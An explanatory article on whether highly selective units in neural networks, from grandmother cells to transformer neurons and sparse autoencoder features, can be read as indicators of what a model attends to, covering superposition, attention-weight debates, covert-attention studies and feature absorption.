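# Highly selective units as readable indicators of what a neural network attends to

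## Neurons, selectivity and the idea of a readable unit

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and the next layer computes its own list from them. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers should represent. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, and the activations take whatever values help produce those outputs. Even so, some activations are clearly related to the input. One number in an image model may be large for photographs of butterflies and close to zero for almost everything else, and one in a language model may be large wherever the text is Python code.

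A unit is any single quantity inside a network that can be read as a number. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, would like to use units as indicators, so that they could see what a model is attending to by looking at one number. An indicator unit is a unit that somebody has proposed using in this way. Its selectivity is the degree to which it responds to one kind of input and not to others, which can be measured in several ways. "Attending" has its everyday sense here and does not refer to attention, a component of many networks.

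### How a neuron gets its value

The most familiar unit is the neuron. It multiplies each activation of the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a case small enough to do by hand. The previous layer has produced the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is

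(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666.

The nonlinear function here is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of about −3.02 for the same three inputs, so the ReLU sets its activation to zero.

Selectivity comes from the weights. Most of the activation of the neuron above comes from the third input, and swapping the first and third inputs lowers the activation from 0.666 to about 0.40. Neurons in real networks have hundreds or thousands of weights. Their inputs are mostly the outputs of earlier layers, so a neuron deep in a network can come to respond to something as abstract as a dog's snout.

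In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the picture and produces a map of values, one for each position. Some researchers call the filter and its map a neuron. Feucht and Bau note that others call the map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, which is clearer. To read a channel as one unit, researchers have to reduce its map to one number, such as the maximum or average.

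Transformers, the design behind today's language models, need a little more care. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. Attention heads add information that they have gathered from other tokens; then a block called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, works on each token separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with *h* for the residual stream after the attention step, the MLP adds

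W₂ σ(W₁*h* + b₁) + b₂,

where the W's are matrices of weights, the b's are constants and σ is the nonlinear function. The neurons are the entries of σ(W₁*h* + b₁). There are typically four times as many of them as there are numbers in the residual stream, according to Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, who count a neuron as having fired when its value is positive. Each neuron has a separate value at every token. Some newer models, Llama 3 among them, use gated MLPs, in which a second quantity multiplies the neuron's activation, and anyone who reports a neuron there has to say which number they read.

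Unlike a neuron, an attention head outputs a list of numbers, and its attention weights show which earlier tokens it draws on. The residual stream does consist of single numbers, but they have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically even though every individual number has changed. In the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the coordinates a special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for places such as convolutional layers and transformer MLPs. It makes sense to ask there whether a neuron means something, though the answer may still be no.

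### Grandmother cells

The hope of reading single units comes from neuroscience and predates modern neural networks. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces it to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, whose recordings from the visual system in the early 1960s revealed cells tuned to particular simple patterns. At each successive stage of processing, the cells were more selective for the pattern and more tolerant of its position in the visual field. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extended this work in 1967 by predicting "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. He expected these neurons to be grouped in areas of the cortex, so that destroying an area would remove the ability to recognize a whole category.

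The better-known name, "grandmother cell", was partly a joke. In a lecture at MIT around 1969, Jerome Lettvin told of a fictional neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether in person, in a photograph or in caricature. The surgeon removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy afterwards understands what a mother is but cannot recall having had one, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. *The Value of Failure in Science* describes how quickly the term spread in the 1970s. The surgeon's method is quite sound as an experimental design, since he identifies the selective cells by recording from them, then removes them to see what is lost. In the story, thousands of cells do the same job.

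The rival view is population coding, also called ensemble coding, in which each cell responds somewhat to many things and a pattern across the whole group represents a particular grandmother. One cell might respond to wrinkles, among other things, and another to white hair. Horace Barlow proposed an intermediate view in 1972, in which a small number of "cardinal" cells represent each percept. By then, Gross's laboratory had found cells in monkeys that fired selectively to faces and hands, which many took as support for grandmother cells. Gross was cautious, because even the most selective face cells usually respond to a variety of other faces too, though more weakly, which looks more like a specialised population than detectors for individuals.

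In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that memory depends on. The most famous cell they recorded fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and not to 80 pictures of other people and places, as *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* recounts. The same cell did not fire when Aniston stood beside Brad Pitt, and it responded to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow without Aniston, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. The label "Jennifer Aniston is in the picture" is therefore wrong, although it fits the responses to the first 87 pictures, which resemble those of a grandmother cell.

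Later recordings have the same problem. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes 314 units that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, only 86 of which also responded to the written name. The paper notes that the silent units might have responded to a concept that wasn't shown. By the same reasoning, a unit that responded to one picture might well have responded to another outside the set. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a cell that fired to the actor Mr. T and also to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, though all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. They attribute this to an association the patient had learned. Other researchers argue that some such cells track visual resemblance between faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the evidence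 for this comes from studies that showed each picture only once and used a lax threshold for counting a response. Their criticism seems fair, though they are a party to the dispute.

*Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues that such cells have no causal effect, partly because its authors could find no reported patient who had lost recognition of just one highly familiar object. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if many cells respond to the same grandmother, as Gross allows, the loss of a few would go unnoticed.

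Artificial networks also have highly selective neurons, such as a "Spider-Man neuron" in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht gives her own view that the comparison with brain cells is a little odd, since training on captions pushes CLIP towards this kind of abstraction. Artificial neurons are also easier to study. A neuroscientist records a few hundred cells for a few hours, whereas anyone with a copy of an artificial network can record every neuron on a million inputs and switch off whichever they like.

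### Three concepts in two neurons

Artificial networks have their own form of population coding, and it is the main reason not to rely on a single neuron. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It stores each concept as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of values across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

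*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case with three concepts in two dimensions. Here the concepts are a butterfly, French text and snow, and their directions are 120 degrees apart. This toy model omits the nonlinear function at this layer, so its two "neurons" can take negative values. With one suitable choice of axes, their values are as follows.

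| In the input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| French text | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 0 | −1 |
| Butterfly and French text | 0 | 1 |
| Butterfly and snow | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher tests neuron 2 on butterflies, snow and blank images. Its activations are 0.5, −1 and 0, so it seems to detect butterflies. But its activation is also 0.5 on a page of French with no butterfly, and −0.5 on a butterfly in the snow. The neuron therefore gives false positives and also misses some butterflies.

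Later layers can still tell the concepts apart by using both neurons. To detect a butterfly, a later layer can multiply the two readings by 0.87 and 0.5, the butterfly's own pattern, add the products and apply a ReLU. A butterfly alone gives 1. French text or snow alone gives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The same calculation works for the other two concepts with their own patterns, and recovery is exact as long as only one of the three is present. When all three appear together, the readings cancel, so no method can distinguish that input from an empty one.

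This works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller example, in which two independent concepts share one number, one as +1 and the other as −1. If each occurs with probability *p*, a ReLU readout recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance in each. That share is about 0.99 when each concept occurs in 1 percent of inputs, but only 0.57 when each occurs in 30 percent. Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small networks to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were common, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

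These are toy models, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise without it. If two concepts have a neuron each and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, although the directions are still at right angles. A neuron that responds to both is ambiguous to read whatever the cause, so how often this happens matters much more to the reader than why. Elhage and colleagues point to neurons in the early layers of an image classifier that cleanly detect curves, but they describe clean neurons as apparently rare in large language models.

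### Four instruments

Researchers who study such units often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a named concept from a layer's activations. The probe weighs all the layer's neurons together, so it can detect a concept that no single neuron isolates. A high score shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but not that the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, with nearly all of them constrained to be zero for any given input. Each number is a learned feature, a unit fitted to the original network afterwards rather than part of it, and usually corresponds to a direction across many neurons. Researchers disagree about whether learned features are better indicators than neurons.

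Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a large set of features, most of which are inactive on any given input. It learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features describe what the block does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features describe what one set of activations contains.

Ablation is the neural network equivalent of the surgery in Lettvin's story. The researcher replaces a unit's activity with zero or with its average, runs the network again and checks how the output changes. Feucht and Bau report that zeroing a single snow unit in one scene classifier cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent.

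### One unit, one thing

If a unit activates for butterflies and, as far as anyone has checked, for nothing else, we can conclude that the network's activations carried information about butterflies on the inputs tested. Shi and colleagues place this claim on the lowest of six levels. The highest requires an account of the computation that correctly predicts what the network will do in situations the account was not fitted to. The observation alone does not establish any of the higher levels. The unit may respond just as strongly to something nobody tested, such as a page of French. The network may also compute the unit's activation without using it to produce an answer. And when the unit's activation is zero, a hundred other neurons may still clearly represent a butterfly.

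## Stating what the unit is supposed to indicate

Anyone who finds a unit that butterflies activate will want to go further and say that the model is attending to the butterfly. In everyday speech, that can mean three things. It can mean that the attention weights, which set how much an attention mechanism draws from each part of the input, fall mostly on the butterfly. It can mean that the network's activations carry information about the butterfly. Or it can mean that the output depends on the butterfly, so that a beetle in the same place would have led to a different answer. In the examples that come most easily to mind, all three are true, and people then offer evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

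### Nine patches and a plane

A very small network is enough to separate the three. Suppose it has to name the object in a picture made of nine patches, eight showing background and one showing a plane, a car or a bird. An earlier stage has reduced each patch to a single number: 0 for background, −5 for a plane, 5 for a car and 10 for a bird. The attention mechanism uses these numbers as scores and turns them into weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* to each score and divides by the total. The network then multiplies each patch's number by its weight and adds up the results. A simple classifier names the object from this sum: "plane" below 2, "car" between 2 and 7, and "bird" above 7. The network therefore names a plane correctly while giving almost all the weight to the background. These numbers are illustrative, but *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey,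 Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) reports the same flaw in networks produced by ordinary training.

| Object | Score | Attention weight on the object | Blend | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | −5 | 0.1% | 0.0 | plane |
| Car | 5 | 95% | 4.7 | car |
| Bird | 10 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | bird |

The output is always right, but in the picture of the plane, 99.9 percent of the attention weight falls on background. The activations do register the plane. Only a plane patch ever has the value −5, so a researcher could detect every plane without a mistake by reading that number. The network outputs "plane", however, because the picture contains no car and no bird. If somebody paints background over the plane, the blend is still 0 and the output is still "plane", but if somebody replaces the plane with a car, the output changes.

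So the network attends to the background, to the plane, or to the absence of cars and birds, depending on what "attends to" means. The example also shows that a claim about dependence is incomplete unless it names the alternative. The answer to whether the output depends on the plane changes if the alternative is a car instead of empty background.

### Whether attention weights explain predictions

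In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention Is Not Explanation*, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. As the second title suggests, rejecting an argument against attention weights does not show that the weights explain predictions. The question is hard to settle with ordinary data because nobody knows for certain which words or pixels a good model should rely on.

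Pandey and colleagues therefore devised a task in which the right place to look is known. In selective dependence classification, each input consists of *m* segments, and exactly one of them, the foreground, determines the label:

L(x₁, …, xₘ) = g(x_f),

where *f* is the position of the foreground segment and *g* gives its class. The training data contain the labels but not the positions. The network scores the segments, blends them and classifies the blend, as in the example of the plane. Its focus is correct when the foreground segment gets the highest score.

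Small networks reached 100 percent accuracy on this task with correct focus in only about 67 percent of cases, for more than one reason. In one version, simple functions existed that would have got both the label and the focus right every time, but training, which rewards only the correct label, settled on others. In another, the scoring function was too simple to separate foreground from background, and the classifier made up for its mistakes. Elsewhere, the classifier was flexible enough to work out the class from an almost even average of the nine segments, so nothing in training pushed the weights to improve.

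On mosaics of nine small photographs, with cars, planes and birds as the foreground, a standard softmax network had 95 percent accuracy and 80 percent correct focus. Replacing the softmax with sparsemax, a function that sets many weights to exactly zero, raised correct focus to 91 percent, while accuracy hardly changed. Two networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ quite a lot in how trustworthy their attention weights are.

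Still, 80 percent is far above the 11 percent expected by chance, and other evidence also supports the weights. Pandey and colleagues took a captioning model trained without any information about where objects are, and compared its attention map with the true box around the object whenever it produced a word such as "dog". Alignment averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect, against 0.24 for 20 patches picked at random. *Attention maps reveal stimulus-dependent retinal population codes* describes a model that decodes the stimulus shown to a retina from the activity of its cells. Removing the cells with the highest attention weights damaged the decoding much faster than removing cells at random, especially when the stimulus was a flash.

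It seems best to treat attention weights as evidence about what a network depends on, and to measure how often that evidence is wrong for each model. The figures for the mosaics come from networks with a single attention step, whereas a large language model has many heads in each of dozens of layers. By the later layers, the position of one word already holds information from many others, so a heavy weight on that position is not necessarily a heavy weight on the word itself.

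### A selective neuron fed by unselective attention

Attention weights can also be nearly uninformative even when the neurons they feed are quite selective. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Some of these heads spread their weight broadly over the preceding text, with slightly more on nearby words and only a weak preference for particular words, so their attention weights look much the same for a sermon and a football report.

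What a head takes from one word normally depends on all the others, because the softmax divides by a total. For a head that spreads its weight over hundreds of words, the total is a sum of many small terms and varies little between texts with a similar mix of words. Gibson measures it on a single calibration text and treats it as a constant from then on. Every word in the vocabulary then makes a fixed contribution to a given neuron, and the combined input from six such heads is roughly

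Σᵢ pᵢ c(wᵢ),

where pᵢ is a weight that depends on the position of the word and c(wᵢ) is the word's own contribution. One can therefore rank the whole vocabulary by its effect on a neuron without running the model on a large collection of text.

The words that push neuron 704 up the most include "favour", "colour", "Labour", "BBC" and "London". Those that push it down the most include "favor", "color", "mom", "Texas" and "baseball". Gibson labels it a neuron for Commonwealth as opposed to American English. It was inactive throughout the calibration text, so a researcher looking only at that text would have missed it. Gibson found well over a hundred context-sensitive neurons in this way, including ones for astronomy, religion and computer code.

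Across 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the approximation and the heads' true contribution was 0.95. The approximation is less accurate where common words such as "the" are unusually frequent or rare. For the religion neuron, it underestimates the contribution when the text is the Bible. The method covers only the first layer, and Gibson leaves out models with rotary position encoding, a newer way of representing word order, because their heads are much harder to analyse.

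I would not trust the label as far as the arithmetic.

The words that raise the neuron's activation include British spellings and British subjects, but also "Dublin" and the euro sign, which have nothing to do with the Commonwealth. An American newspaper's story about the BBC would contain some words that raise the activation and others that lower it. "Text about Britain and its neighbours" fits the list about as well as "Commonwealth English", and which activations count as false alarms depends on which description is used.

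### The hope in five premises

To read a neuron like this one as an indicator, one has to assume several things:

1. Some units respond to one kind of thing.
2. People can name that thing correctly.
3. The unit's activity tracks something the model uses to produce its output.
4. All of this still holds on inputs that nobody has tested.
5. Reading the unit beats the alternatives, such as a linear probe on the whole layer or a direct look at the input.

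This kind of chain is weaker than it seems. If each of its five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

Neuron 704 is fairly selective, but its name is less well supported. Gibson's derivation covers what flows into the neuron, not what later layers do with its output. The derivation does help with new inputs, because its ranking covers every word in the vocabulary, including words missing from the calibration text. For most documents, a list of British spellings would be an easier way to sort them. Reading units seems more useful when the property of interest is not visible in the input, as with the neurons that some researchers propose as warning signs that a language model is making something up.

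Not every purpose needs the whole chain. Someone can use a butterfly unit to sort photographs whether or not the network relies on it. But finding a unit that responds to nationality isn't enough to show that a lending model attends to an applicant's nationality, because the model may well represent nationality without using it.

### Detection, use, control and localisation

The ambiguity in "attending" largely disappears if the person making the claim says which of four things they mean.

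| Claim | For a butterfly unit | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The unit's activity predicts whether a butterfly is present | Error rates on fresh inputs, including moths, flowers and other near misses |
| Use | The network relies on the unit when it responds to butterflies | A change to the unit alone, with the input left as it was, that alters the output |
| Control | Changing the unit changes behaviour in a predictable way | Effects of the expected kind and size, and little change elsewhere |
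| Localisation | This unit and no other carries the information | A search for butterfly information in the rest of the network that finds none |

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out the steps between such claims in more detail. They first observe that every result depends partly on how it was measured, then add five principles. Researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, distinguish information that a network represents from information it uses, and distinguish showing that a component matters from knowing what it does. They should then work out how the components depend on one another, and check which parts of the account still hold under different conditions or after a fresh training run. The paper offers no new experiments, but the cases it collects show why each step needs its own evidence.

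The distinction between detecting a property and using it has the best support. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

Control is hard to interpret. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but permanently destroying the region disrupts it only for a while. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect is larger than the region's own contribution. A related problem occurs in language models, where later components partly compensate after a researcher removes an attention head. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component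 performs and predicting which quantities should change and which should stay the same. Control also does not imply that the network normally uses the unit, because forcing a unit far above its normal range may change the output even if the unit plays no part in ordinary processing.

Localisation is the most demanding of the four claims, and selective units make it tempting. Researchers could still decode the details of a task from prefrontal cortex recordings after excluding the individually selective neurons. When mice prepare a movement, both hemispheres are used to hold the plan, so neither is its only location. Activity recovers quickly after one hemisphere is briefly silenced, but after both were silenced it had not recovered by the time the mouse had to act. Gibson gives a modest example of the same thing in GPT-2 Small, where another first-layer neuron, number 300, also activates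 on British English.

### When tuning and function diverge

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, compared units' selectivity with their influence on the output in VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. For each channel and each of 20 object categories, they computed a tuning value, which is how far the channel's response to that category differs from its average response. They also computed a gradient value, which indicates whether a small increase in the channel's activity would make the network more or less likely to choose the category.

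The correlation between a channel's tuning to a category and its gradient for that category was about 0.2 in the early layers and about 0.5 in the late ones. This is above chance but lower than it would be if selective channels drove the matching answer. Even in the last four convolutional layers, some channels with a strong preference for a category had gradient values near zero or below it. Increasing the activity of a channel that responds strongly to a category could therefore make the network less likely to name that category. A gradient describes only small changes from the current state, so a negative value does not prove that a channel always lowers the likelihood of its preferred category, but it does show that influence cannot be inferred from tuning alone.

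Lindsay and Miller then imitated a theory from neuroscience that attention strengthens the responses of neurons tuned to what an animal is looking for and weakens the rest. They multiplied each channel's response by 1 + β*t*, where *t* is its tuning value for the sought category and β sets the strength. With β at 0.75 and an average absolute tuning value of 0.38, the typical change was 28.5 percent. The network had to decide whether a category was present in two overlaid photographs or in a grid of four, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Its accuracy without the adjustment was 64.4 percent on overlaid images and 55.6 percent on grids. Applying the adjustment at the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on overlaid images and 22.8 on grids.

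At the last layer, adjusting channels by their tuning worked as well as adjusting them by gradient, but in the middle layers gradients did significantly better. The last-layer result came from adjusting all of the layer's channels together, so some individual channels could still have the wrong sign. As the strength of the adjustment, β, increased, false positives eventually rose so much that overall performance fell.

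Attention can also change what units respond to without that change improving performance. In a smaller network, *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* attributes the benefit of attention to the scaling of activity. Attention also shifts which part of the image each unit covers, and anyone recording from the units would notice these shifts, but they do not produce the benefit.

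### A network that learned to use a cue

In psychology, covert attention means prioritising a place without moving the eyes. Hermann von Helmholtz demonstrated it on himself in a dark room. He kept his gaze on the centre of a page, attended to a region off to one side and lit the page for an instant. He could make out letters in the attended region but missed others closer to where he was looking.

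The standard laboratory version is the cueing task. A faint tilted line may appear on the left or right of a noisy image, and the observer reports whether it is there. A box also appears on one side, and when the line is present, it is inside the box 80 percent of the time. People are better at detecting the line when it appears inside the box. Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein reported the same effect in simple image networks in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks* (2024), although nobody had built in an attention mechanism or specified what the box meant.

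A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the line is present on half of all trials, and let the evidence at each location be a ratio: how much more probable the pixels there are if the line is present than if there is only noise. An ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of the image, multiplies the ratio at the boxed location by 0.8 and the other by 0.2, and adds them. If the ratio is 5 where the line is and 0.5 at the empty location, a correctly placed box gives

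0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.1,

which means an 80 percent probability that the line is present. With the box on the wrong side the sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, and the probability is 58 percent. The observer has examined both locations equally well. The box changes only how much each piece of evidence counts.

In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein classified all 180,000 units in each of ten separately trained copies of the network. Each copy had three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, in which a unit receives input from the entire previous layer. The researchers compared each unit's responses to probe images with and without the line and the box on either side.

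In the early layers, units responded to either the line or the box at one location, and rarely to both. Units that responded to both were most common in the first fully connected layer. Some, like the attention-related neurons in textbooks, responded to a line in one place, and more strongly when the box surrounded it. Cue-inhibitory units became less active when the box appeared. Location-summation units responded to lines and boxes on either side. Location-opponent units became more active for a line and box on one side and less active for the same pair on the other. In UC Santa Barbara's *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types*, senior author Miguel Eckstein compares the opponent units to colour-opponent cells, which red light excites and green light inhibits.

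High activity in an opponent unit shows which side the line and box are on, but in a summation unit it doesn't show the side and may come from the box alone.

Srivastava and colleagues describe four ways in which the box affects sensitivity to the line. One resembles the ideal observer's weighted sum. Two others involve opponency between locations, either alone or mixed with summation, and the last involves the ReLU. For example, suppose a unit with a ReLU receives 1 from the line, 1 from the box and a constant −1.5. The line alone gives a sum of −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, and so does the box alone. Together they give 0.5. The unit seems to become sensitive to the line once attention arrives only because the box's input raises the sum above the ReLU's threshold.

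The number of mechanisms changed during the project. A conference abstract by Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend*, lists two, and the thesis *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks* lists three. This difference illustrates Hu and colleagues' point about measurement. The boundaries between types of unit depend partly on the analyst.

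The team then looked for the same types in mouse brains. Wang, Herman and Krauzlis (2022), in *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention*, had recorded 311 suitable neurons in a midbrain structure that helps direct attention. Mice watched two striped patches with their heads held still and licked a spout when a patch tilted. A cue indicated which patch to watch. Of the 311 neurons, 87 were significantly more active when the cue was on the side they covered. Wang and colleagues compared these trials with trials without a cue and concluded that the brain enhances the cued location and suppresses the other side little or not at all.

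In the reanalysis, Srivastava and colleagues found cue-inhibitory, location-summation and location-opponent cells in the same recordings. This is compatible with the original reading, because the average response of hundreds of neurons can rise while the responses of a minority fall. One type of cell found in the networks, with summation for lines and opponency for boxes, was not found in the mice. Still, the comparison shows that the networks were a successful source of hypotheses, and that the other three response patterns exist in both the networks and the mice. Showing that these cells are used would require, for example, switching off the opponent units and finding that the advantage of a correctly placed box shrinks.

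### Selection or statistics

Even if all the classifications are correct, one can still doubt that the units have anything to do with attention. In their commentary on the study, *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, Chapman and Denison (2025) argue that the networks learned which image features go together. Lines mostly appeared inside boxes during training, so units tuned to the combination emerged. The network can use these units when the box is in the right place, but they don't help when the line appears outside the box, so accuracy drops. On this account, a joint unit detects a line in a box, and its responses don't support calling it a sign that the network is attending to the left.

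Chapman and Denison give two reasons for thinking that human attention involves more than an ideal observer's weighting. First, people are flexible. A person waiting for a hired car can learn its colour and immediately look for it, without training, or attend to a place without knowing what will appear there. Second, people have limited capacity. In some experiments, a second cue, shown afterwards, tells them with certainty which location to report on. The ideal observer's weighting would then not favour the location cued first, yet people still do better there and worse elsewhere. Chapman and Denison expect that a network trained on this version would ignore the first cue, and they note that Srivastava and colleagues expect the same.

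The point about capacity seems to me the stronger one.

It identifies an observation for which the two accounts predict different results, whereas the point about flexibility depends partly on how much the networks were trained on. In the 2024 study, Srivastava and colleagues found that the cueing effect carried over to cues that had not appeared in training, so the networks had learned something broader than one particular box. Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein have since examined whether words can act as cues in networks that take in both images and language.

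Learned statistics also matter in animals. *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus* reports that a cue's effect on neurons in the deeper layers of the colliculus grew as mice got better at the task. Chapman and Denison accept that statistical learning may explain a good part of what researchers record from heavily trained animals. If so, some neurons that textbooks describe as showing attention may need the same, more modest label as the network units.

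The disagreement matters to anyone who reads a joint unit as an indicator, because the unit's response reflects the 80 percent rule under which the network trained. If the box later becomes uninformative, a person can be told so in one sentence and stop favouring it. The network's weights won't change, so the unit will still respond most strongly to lines inside boxes, and a reader who has labelled it "attending to the likely location" will be wrong about which location is likely.

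## Single neurons or learned features as the units to read

Researchers who want to interpret a language model's units mainly choose between neurons, which the model computes itself, and learned features, which researchers fit afterwards with a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. By 2024 the field had largely settled on learned features. The question is open again in late 2026 because several groups have found that neurons look much better when one reads the right values and ignores weak activations.

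### The case for learned features

The theoretical case for reading learned features rather than single neurons rests on superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that a network with more concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron. A sparse autoencoder with a million features, however, has room for a million concepts.

This argument does not show that every neuron is ambiguous. A network could give some concepts a neuron each and make the rest share neurons, and Elhage and colleagues did find some neurons that each represented a single concept. Also, no one can count a model's concepts directly to confirm that they outnumber its neurons. The case for learned features therefore depends mostly on experiments.

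The autoencoder in the best-known of these experiments works as follows. Given a list of activations *x*, feature *i* has the value

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · *x* + bᵢ),

and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the pattern that feature *i* writes. Training minimises

‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activity, so training keeps most features at zero on any given input.

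Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024; reissued as a preprint in May 2026), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders of this kind, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on photographs of it, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another activates on division by zero and on a misspelt variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers set this feature to three times its maximum activation while the model processed correct code, the model produced an error message.

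To test whether neurons would work as well, the researchers drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activity on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. Claude 3 Opus also rated how well the activating text matched each description, and the features scored higher. When the researchers inspected 50 random units of each kind themselves, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. For 82 percent of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the features were not simply copies of existing neurons.

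Random sampling makes this better evidence than a set of selected striking examples. However, the ratings measured only whether the concept is present when the unit is active. Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty measuring whether a feature activates whenever its concept appears, and learned features have since proved weakest in this respect.

### Missing variance and dead features

The autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent as error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this kind of error and could predict about half of it with a linear function of the original activations, so a good deal of it is not random noise. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. A model may therefore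 represent a concept that is missing from a list of features, and a longer list may not include it either.

Larger autoencoders also had a higher share of dead features, which Templeton and colleagues defined as features that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of the features were dead in their smallest autoencoder, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest.

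### A feature that skips the word "short"

A feature for mathematics in a small autoencoder may split into separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One feature activates on words starting with a lower-case "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Splitting is fairly harmless because someone who knows about both features can read both.

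Absorption is much harder to notice. In another autoencoder for the same model, feature 6510 seems to indicate that a word starts with S. It activates on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". Feature 1085 activates on "short" instead and also supplies the first-letter information.

The training objective explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two patterns, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. If two features each write one pattern, the activity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If a single feature writes both, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the single feature, and the general "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short".

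Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. But when one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept failed to activate exactly when both were present.

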